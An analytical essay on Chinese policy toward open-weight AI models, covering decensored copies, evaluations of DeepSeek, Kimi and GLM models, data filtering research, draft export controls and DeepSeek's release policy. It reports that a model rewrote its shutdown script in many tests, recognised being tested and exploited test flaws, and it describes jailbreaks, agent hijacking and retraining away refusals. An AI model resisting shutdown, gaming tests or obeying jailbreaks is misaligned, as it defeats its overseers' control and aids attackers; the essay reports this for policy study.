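Analysts disagree about whether the two halves of the speech carry equal weight. Schaefer points out that Chinese leaders often list principles in order of priority, and concludes that China has no intention of retreating from open source, although she also expects much more regulation. Webster thinks the halves are equally important, and traces them to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. He also warns against reading too much into the praise of "open source and openness", a phrase Chinese planners were already using in 2017, before large language models existed.

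The word "controllable" is as vague as *anquan*. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it can even refer to a preference for domestic technology. She considers the explicit reference to loss of control more significant because it is the first time Xi is known to have applied the term specifically to AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the sentence containing that reference. But it also omits many other sentences and keeps the passage on human control, so the omission probably means little.

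The agencies' actions are better evidence of indecision than Xi's speech praising open source. The Ministry of Commerce's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting advanced models became public about ten days before the speech. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the talks raised the idea of using the National Security Law against anyone who leaks or steals AI technology. Schaefer describes regulators as reacting week by week to problems that nobody had foreseen, including whether a foreign company could modify an open model and extract technology that China wants to keep. This worry about modified copies concerns the loss of technology rather than the loss of censorship.

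The ministry's draft export controls of October 2026 did not resolve the question either. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), interprets them as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but has chosen not to for now.

On political content, though, the government's practice has been steady for almost two years. The new content standard took effect in November 2025, more than eight months after the release of R1 1776, and placed no duty on developers that only publish weights. The Supreme People's Court then eased the liability of open-source developers in 2026. Chinese leaders have praised development and security together for more than a decade, so another speech praising both is weak evidence of indecision. Officials seem unsure how to handle very capable models and the loss of technology to foreigners, but they show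 few signs of doubt about decensored copies, even if nobody ever formally decided to accept them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and different agencies may have different reasons. But each would imply different behavior by the government.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| The public in China is what matters | Strict rules for Chinese apps and hosting sites; little interest in copies abroad | The Interim Measures and the CAC's 2026 campaign fit this |
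| Controls at home contain the copies | More concern about small models than large ones; action against people who share decensored files in China | Scholars propose the strictest controls for the most capable models |
| The gains outweigh the loss | Openness lasts while foreign adoption grows; any limits are selective | Officials celebrate downloads and derivatives |
| The slant serves Beijing | Pressure on developers to make the slant hard to remove and extend it to more languages | No known rule requires this, and many licences allow any change |
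| Officials have not decided | Agencies pull in different directions; policy changes suddenly after an incident | The Ministry of Commerce discussed limits in the month that Xi praised open source |

The explanations that fit this record best are that officials focus on the domestic public and that openness brings benefits. They support each other because, if copies abroad do the government little harm, even a modest benefit justifies publishing the weights. Surveillance at home, not the price of hardware, keeps that harm low. Indecision better explains how officials treat advanced capabilities than how they treat political speech.

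Webster doubts that China's tolerance of open releases needs much explanation. Asking why China has not barred them assumes that it had reason to, and he suspects that this assumption comes from outsiders' theories about how Chinese leaders see threats. He compares the question to one that American political scientists kept asking, which was why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. His doubt seems justified for political content. Chinese censors have lived for decades with foreign newspapers, exile publishers and Wikipedia, which give uncensored accounts of 1989 to anyone outside the firewall, so a decensored Chinese model gives foreigners little that they could not already read.

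## Whether safeguards against dangerous misuse survive release

It matters more if a released model loses its refusals to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons than if it loses its refusals to discuss the history of 1989, because such help might be much harder to find elsewhere. Developers teach both kinds of refusal in post-training, and outsiders can undo both.

### Refusals with a common origin

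In post-training, a model may learn from examples to refuse requests about Tiananmen and about making a nerve agent. This training does little to erase what the model learned in its main training run. R1, for example, contained much of the information about Chinese politics that it refused to give. If a model has also learned dangerous biology, only its refusals keep a user with the weights from getting that information.

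CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests Chinese models for the Department of Commerce. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) states that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist prompts written to bypass them.

DeepSeek gave much the same warning about its own work in a September 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which says that further training could compromise the built-in protections of a public model. The paper rates R1's safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better when DeepSeek's risk control system is running. That system filters DeepSeek's own service, so people who download R1 get only the moderate level of safety.

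Political refusals and safety refusals come from the same stage of training, but a developer can remove the political ones and keep the safety ones, as Microsoft did with R1. Someone with worse intentions could presumably do the reverse.

Political control may survive retraining better than protection against misuse. When companies retrained Chinese models, the political refusals mostly disappeared, but some of the official slant remained. Safety training has no real equivalent of that slant. Once a model agrees to help with an attack, only its knowledge and its ability to apply that knowledge limit the user.

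### Party narratives and malicious requests in the same models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that covered politics and misuse. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The results therefore describe the weights without DeepSeek's service filter.

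CAISI's political test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. In the misuse test, it combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt so that a model ignores its safety training. It also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

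| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to malicious requests with a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

CAISI called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, but it still responded to nearly every malicious request when testers used a well-known jailbreak. In December 2025 CAISI also described it as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek had therefore trained a model that kept close to the party line but could easily be made to help with crimes.

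The two results are not directly comparable, because CAISI used jailbreaks for the malicious requests but asked the political questions without them. A jailbreak might have weakened the effect of the political training too. The percentages also measure different things. A model that repeats a party narrative in only 12% of its answers can still refuse or evade many of the other questions.

The evaluation's harshest critic is Hartford, who makes the uncensored Dolphin models and calls the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. The politics are visible, since President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the work and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". Hartford also objects that some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and that CAISI looked for Chinese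 bias but not American bias.

CAISI's comparison included only one open model from a developer other than DeepSeek, gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong that it left out other open models. But without a Llama or Mistral model, the evaluation can't show whether DeepSeek's results are particular to DeepSeek or typical of open models. The 8% figure for American models also offers little reassurance about gpt-oss, because anyone with its weights can retrain it and doesn't need a jailbreak.

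None of this undermines the finding that the published DeepSeek weights offered very little resistance to misuse. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. That is plausible, and Chinese regulation gave DeepSeek little reason to spend more, since the content standard does not test whether a model will help with cyberattacks or weapons. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the documentation for the next model, V3.2, mentioned no safety testing before release, though DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results.

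Political training was uneven across languages in another Chinese company's model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. When CAISI tested it on a larger set of political questions, its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Misuse safeguards this uneven would be almost useless, because an attacker could switch languages.

### Hacking help that needed no jailbreak

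By the summer of 2026 some Chinese models had become better at refusing malicious requests. In July CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, again running the weights on its own servers. CAISI made 30 requests related to hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and the publicly available jailbreaks CAISI tried often made its answers less detailed.

However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent from ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws). The tasks did not mention a malicious purpose. Security engineers also write exploits, to show that a flaw is serious, so a model that always refused such work would be much less useful to defenders. An attacker who doesn't mention a motive can therefore get the same help as an engineer.

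GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. CAISI left the model's trained-in refusals in place, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Later that month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations against simulated targets. Releasing the weights therefore removed little protection against its use for hacking.

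K3's political training was much stronger than its training against hacking, judging by how much less often it complied with China-critical requests in *InfoOps Bench*. Nobody used the same test for both, so the comparison is rough, but the difference fits the priorities of the Chinese content standard. It also fits the market, since customers pay for models that are good with software.

K3 was still much worse at hacking than the best American models. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

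The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which an attacker has to work through in 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven of ten.

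The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and had already given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack. A well-run company would be a harder target, but many small firms, clinics and schools have nobody monitoring their networks.

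The agencies report the gap between K3 and American models only in task scores, but CAISI has estimated the gap in months for other Chinese models. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in overall ability. A capability that only closed models have today may therefore appear in a downloadable model within a year.

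The difference may be smaller in practice than these scores suggest. The agencies switched off the American models' service filters to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. A criminal might well prefer a weaker model that blocks no requests to a stronger one that blocks many. UK AISI concluded from its own study of open-weight models that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before such capabilities become available without the safeguards that closed models have (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

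### What a service filter adds

Concordia AI's November 2026 evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, gives the clearest measure of how much protection a developer loses when it publishes a model without the service filter. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, with a fee agreed in advance regardless of the outcome. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings.

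Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro through an API, with and without guardrails (the provider's service filters). The tests covered five areas of risk: cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In the result that got the most attention, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of test cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026). A month earlier, an unnamed Chinese AI-safety group had reported that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026).

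These results concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. In misuse, the model does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. Ordinary customers who run the model on their own servers without adding guardrails are the most exposed to the shutdown problem, a concern that Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) raises for businesses. A criminal with a copy of the weights might never encounter the shutdown problem.

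The 40% figure also may not reflect real use, where the model could behave better or worse. Concordia found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. It also tended to look up answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment. Overall, Concordia found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret for long.

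In Concordia's misuse tests, the model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers kept adapting their jailbreaks to its answers. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Publishing the weights removes that protection, so the loss is greatest in biology, one of the areas where misuse could kill the most people.

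*DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia considered the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April version but warned that skilled attackers could get around its safeguards. Concordia's testers worked only through an API and did not retrain the model, so someone with the weights could do more than they could. The American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

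How much this matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. 范 reports that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a real online target by itself. In biology, it beat the human baseline on some measures, and Concordia thought it might reduce the expertise needed for some laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

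DeepSeek can use the filter-free tests in its December policy to learn whether a release would be dangerous, but the tests do not make the weights safer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can make the weights themselves safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. If someone then removes the refusals, the model will be willing to help but will know much less about the dangerous subject.

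The best evidence that the effects of filtering training data survive retraining comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They built a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon, and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

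The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. Safeguards added in post-training had usually failed after a few dozen steps of such retraining, where a step is one small update to the weights. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly as much text as 2,000 books.

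By comparison, Perplexity removed R1's political refusals with about 40,000 prompts and answers. Perplexity mostly had to change how the model used information it had already learned, while someone attacking a filtered model has to train it on a new subject. The attacker also has to find good training material, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. An agent that can search the web or read scientific papers may therefore recover some of what the filter removed. The evidence is also limited because the models were far smaller than Kimi K3, and a test of knowledge shows only indirectly how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

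A 2026 study suggests that filtering training data may still work for large models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The larger the model, the better this worked. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even these models were small, so nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds at the size of K3.

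Data filtering was less effective for Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left out the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The model gained only some of the missing ability, but this took far less data than the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. Because Evo 2 works with genetic sequences instead of written text, the result may not apply to chatbots. It does show that a filter is weaker where the missing data are compact and easy to obtain.

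OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, the open model in CAISI's comparison. To test the worst case before release, its researchers also trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both areas. OpenAI did not publish a version trained without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

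### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking or politics

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised. A model can help a student with genetics, or a doctor with a diagnosis, without knowing much about how to make a pathogen more harmful. Few paying customers would notice if that knowledge were missing. The filter will still remove some legitimate research, such as work on vaccines, but a developer could offer vetted scientists a less filtered model through a hosted service.

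Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary work. Finding a security flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing one, and a model that writes good software has most of that understanding. A developer could filter malware tutorials out of the training data, but the model could probably work out much of their content from what it knows about programming. To make the model bad at hacking, the developer would have to make it worse at programming, and programming is a large part of what customers want from it. Filtering would therefore have done little to change Kimi K3's behaviour in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

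Political facts are hard to filter out of training data. The Tiananmen crackdown appears in histories, novels, biographies and news articles, many of them mainly about other subjects, so removing every trace would mean throwing out a lot of useful text. A model without these facts could also have trouble meeting the Chinese content standard, which requires it to answer nearly all of the test questions about China's history and political system. And if a developer did remove the facts, anyone could put them back with a few Wikipedia articles. A reliable course in weapons biology would be harder to find and could do much more harm.

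Developers have to filter training data before the main training run, so filtering cannot help with weights that are already public. Chinese developers already screen training data for prohibited material to meet the content standard, and they could add hazardous biology to that screening for their next models. This would take specialist knowledge and some computing power, but not a new kind of system. V4 Pro's scores on Concordia's biology tests suggest that DeepSeek either has not filtered out hazardous biology or has left a good deal of it in.

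## Chinese controls on releasing the most capable weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so the decision to publish is the last point at which a Chinese developer or official can stop a dangerous model from spreading. Scholars have proposed limits on that decision, the Ministry of Commerce has drafted export rules that affect it, and DeepSeek has written conditions for its own releases. The only one of these measures binding today is an interim rule that requires companies to register certain technology exports with the ministry in advance.

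### Proposals for tiered control

In September 2025, two of the government's technical advisory bodies, TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre, published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a published model can spread to models built on it. It also covers the risk that AI will give people the knowledge to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the content tests for chatbots leave out. But the framework is not legally binding, and it does not set a level of capability above which a developer should keep its weights private.

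Chen Bing proposed firmer controls at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. As Cheung and Wang describe the proposal, developers would only have to file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology related to national security would normally stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled scope.

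Such a scheme depends on the boundaries between tiers, and Cheung and Wang report no measure of capability in Chen's proposal. Chinese leaders define national security very broadly, so officials could put almost all leading models or almost none in the top tier.

In research funded by a major National Social Science Fund project, Huang Li calls on the government to draw up a negative list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find security flaws. A regulator could probably apply the part about weapons to a small number of models. Read literally, the part about security flaws would ban the release of most good coding models, including Kimi K3, whose release Xinhua welcomed.

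Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, also favours tiered regulation. The Model Law is independent research by the academy that neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for, and its full title labels it an expert draft.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining tiered control to a general audience. That suggests some official sympathy for the idea, but none of these proposals has legal force.

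### From private talks to an export announcement

By then the Ministry of Commerce had begun its talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which created no publicly known obligations. The officials' idea of using the National Security Law concerned leaks and theft, not companies publishing their own weights.

The talks may have helped shape the export rules that followed. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), officials began preparing the rules in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, said officials kept adjusting some AI entries as the industry changed, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' requests.

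On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (2026), asking for public comments on a plan to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. From that day, companies must also register before they export any of the 40.

The Foreign Trade Law authorises the ministries to draw up the catalogue, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained in answers reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Once the revision takes effect, companies will be barred from exporting the prohibited technologies and will need a licence to export the restricted ones. These rules are still proposals. The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December, so registration is the only new duty in force.

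Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company reports its own identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The announcement does not mention an approval step, so the ministry appears to learn about an export without deciding whether it may go ahead.

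The form suits a sale to a known customer. A company that posts weights online has no particular recipient or destination, and usually charges nothing. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, so publishing the weights fits the announcement's second case.

DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax seem to have read it that way. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that both had registered since the announcement and completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing". It did not name the models or say which company had done what. The account was trying to calm fears that China was about to ban AI exports, so it had a reason to make the process sound easy. If the report is right, registration delayed them by six days at most.

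### What the draft list would restrict

The draft would restrict the export of very large or very capable models. Yuyuan Tantian mentions three thresholds: more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability in the global top ten. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes the draft as restricting models above 2 trillion parameters and omits the other two thresholds, which suggests that crossing any one is enough.

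A model's training data can also put it on the list, whatever its size. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", two categories in China's Data Security Law for information that matters to national security or the public interest.

The draft would restrict AI agents above a certain level of performance, and prohibit their export if they mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Other entries cover the design of AI chips and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

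Two entries in the draft concern hacking. One would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson says that technologies like the first could harm national security and "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. The spokesperson names both the danger and who might cause it, which is much more specific than a promise of AI *anquan*.

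These entries would clearly cover a tool built to produce malware. It is less clear whether they cover a general model such as Kimi K3, which attempts to write exploits when asked. The spokesperson did not say whether such a model counts as technology for finding flaws or generating malicious code.

Open release avoids most of these restrictions. The draft excludes technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not affect copies of R1, V4 or K3. The spokesperson promised that future open-source releases of restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, which would let companies export almost as soon as they declare the export. The promise included no exception for models that can find security flaws. But automatic licences would not cover prohibited technology, so a model trained on core data would presumably have to stay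 in China.

According to Xinhua's report, foreigners may use unpublished restricted models through an API, an app or a website, because the technology stays in China. Small versions that run on a user's own device are outside the controls too. But installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export and gets an automatic licence only in lower-risk cases, such as when the Chinese company uses its own overseas cloud.

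A company could therefore find it easier to release a model to everyone than to sell it to one customer. Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants a restricted Chinese model on its own servers. The developer would need an ordinary licence to install it there privately, but would get an automatic licence to post the same weights on Hugging Face, where the bank could download them.

The arrangement makes sense if the aim is to keep the benefits of open release while stopping a foreign company from quietly acquiring Chinese technology. A government that mainly wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals would instead restrict public release and allow the transfer to the bank, because it can check who the bank is but not who downloads a public file. The arrangement also resembles a rule the Biden administration announced in January 2025, which required licences for exporting the weights of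 advanced closed models but left published weights alone. Cheung and Wang note that the US government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

Yuyuan Tantian defends open weights on safety grounds. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so research institutes, small companies and governments can use open weights to look for dangers and build safety tools. But if they find a danger after release, the ministry cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

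### A model with 60 billion active parameters

Suppose that DeepSeek trains a new model in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, a common design for large models because it saves computing power. In this model, 60 billion parameters are active for each token, and DeepSeek trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is:

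6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about one-seventh of the threshold. With the same design, DeepSeek would need almost 280 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Post-training would add to the total if the ministries count it, but it would have to use about six times as much computing as the main run to bring the total to the threshold.

Training data aside, the draft could therefore restrict the model only because of its size or rank. The size threshold presumably counts all parameters, active or not, as published figures for model size usually do. A version of the model with 1.6 trillion parameters would then be below the threshold, while one with 2.5 trillion would be restricted, even though both took the same amount of computing to train. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would also be restricted if its weights were not already public. A developer who wanted to avoid the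 restriction could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and probably lose little capability.

Rank is harder to plan for because Yuyuan Tantian does not name a leaderboard or a date on which the ranking counts. A model might be twelfth in the world at launch and ninth after an update, or drop out of the top ten within weeks as rivals release new models. It might also be among the best at programming but mediocre at everything else. The ministries could settle this in the final list or in separate guidance, which participants in the consultation hope for.

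Suppose the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks eighth. Under the interim rule, DeepSeek has to register before publishing the weights. Under the draft, it would need a licence but would get one automatically. The process the ministry has described includes no test of whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

### DeepSeek's conditions for its own releases

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 does require tests of that kind. 观察者网 did not explain why the 12-page summary disappeared, and the later *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* still describes the policy as current. The policy is an internal framework, so DeepSeek could have changed or dropped it without breaking the law.

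The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For weapons, DeepSeek looks at whether the model makes any stage easier, from design to use. Loss of control includes self-replication, deception and power-seeking, according to Zhao.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction helps in judging loss of control, but it is less reassuring about misuse of open weights, because users can retrain the model until it does what they want.

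DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the conditions:

| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; guardrail-free evaluation; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
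| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin that DeepSeek has documented internally; approval by the ethics committee |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not decide its level. A model can be mediocre on average and still be L3 in one area.

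DeepSeek takes its red lines, the risks it would not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five across the four areas. Each describes where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model enables that actor to do. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits like the ministry's. This avoids arbitrary results like the one at 2 trillion parameters, but makes it hard for an outsider to prove that the company has broken its own rule.

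程 lists guardrail-free evaluation as a condition for L2, but 观察者网 and 刘 report that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must undergo it, including those at L1. The evaluation turns off the service filters but not the refusals trained into the model. DeepSeek does not appear to have promised to retrain its models to remove those refusals before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without that retraining, a model may look safer in the test than it would be after a skilled attacker modified it.

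The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. This gives the evaluators some protection, but the committee that makes the final decision includes people with a commercial interest in releasing the model.

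### Weak at biology, very good at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek tests its new model and finds it worse at biology than the best model anyone can download, but as good at hacking as the leading closed models. The model would then be L1 for chemical and biological risk and L3 for cyberattack risk.

DeepSeek might well approve the model for its hosted service, where the filters stay in place.

Model weights are released as one set of files, so DeepSeek cannot publish the model's knowledge of biology without also publishing its ability to hack. The release therefore depends on the L3 result, despite the low score in biology.

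With the filters off, the testers measure how much the model helps an attacker. Analysts then estimate how severe and how likely the harm could be, and how uncertain those estimates are. They also estimate how much the model adds to what attackers can already do and how it contributes to the accumulated risk. The policy allows DeepSeek to weigh benefits too, such as letting security teams run the model on their own systems. Finally, the analysts compare the remaining risk with the red line for cyberattack.

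If they find a sufficient margin and the committee approves, DeepSeek can publish. In the model card, it must then state which risks it assessed, summarise the results and explain the decision, but it can keep the full analysis secret.

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, using a different version of the model or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing a model's hacking ability would be difficult without making it worse at programming. Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless announced that they will reduce the cyberattack capability of their advanced models to make open release safer, according to 观察者网. If they succeed, DeepSeek could do the same.

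The commerce ministry would probably not stop the release. A model this good at hacking may well rank in the global top ten, but under the draft it would still get an automatic licence for open release unless the ministries classed it as malicious-code technology. DeepSeek's own committee might therefore be the only body to refuse publication on safety grounds.

For now, L3 is a remote prospect for DeepSeek. Judging by Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro would be L1 in every area.

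Because DeepSeek compares its models with others, its limits can also loosen over time. If a rival publishes a model that is better at hacking, a DeepSeek model that was L2 can become L1 without any change to its weights. A model held back at L3 can become L2 once the leading closed models improve. There is a good argument for this, since publishing a capability that everyone can already download adds little danger. But if several developers reason this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others, and one reckless release loosens the limits for all of them. DeepSeek's analysts are supposed to record cumulative risk as well as the risk that one model adds, which could correct for this if they take it seriously.

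DeepSeek's other safeguards for published weights are modest. 程 reports that the company's licences and terms of use will cover the four kinds of harm. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence allows any use, so the company would have to add terms or rely on a separate document. After release, it will follow public reports and research about the model and accept feedback.

刘 doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet faced that conflict, because it has not announced that it is withholding any model under the policy.

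### What the controls protect

The proposals, state rules and company policy have different aims, although all of them could limit the release of a powerful model.

| Control | Legal force in early December 2026 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Public safety, among many other aims |
| Chen Bing's three tiers | None; a scholar's proposal | National security and strategic technology |
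| Huang Li's negative list | None; a scholar's proposal | Public safety and computer systems |
| Interim export registration | Binding since 16 October | The government's knowledge of what leaves China |
| Draft export list | None until the ministries adopt it | Technological advantage, state data and secrets, and to some extent public safety |
| DeepSeek's risk policy | Voluntary; the public summary has disappeared from its website | Public safety |

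The draft export list is the hardest to classify. Its entries on chips and computing clusters protect China's technological advantage rather than prevent misuse, since a criminal with a downloaded model needs neither. The entries on core and important data protect information that someone might extract from a model. Yuyuan Tantian says the list is also meant to catch sensitive technology that leaves China under cover of business cooperation. Only the entries on malicious code and security flaws deal directly with misuse by outsiders, though the spokesperson gave those two threats as a reason for the AI controls as a whole.

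DeepSeek's policy deals almost entirely with harm to the public, although the company also promises to protect its systems against theft of the weights. It has no rule against giving foreigners a technological advantage. Under this policy, DeepSeek could therefore publish a chip-design model that worried the commerce ministry, provided the model was weak in the four risk areas. The ministry might also let DeepSeek publish a model that DeepSeek's own committee would reject.

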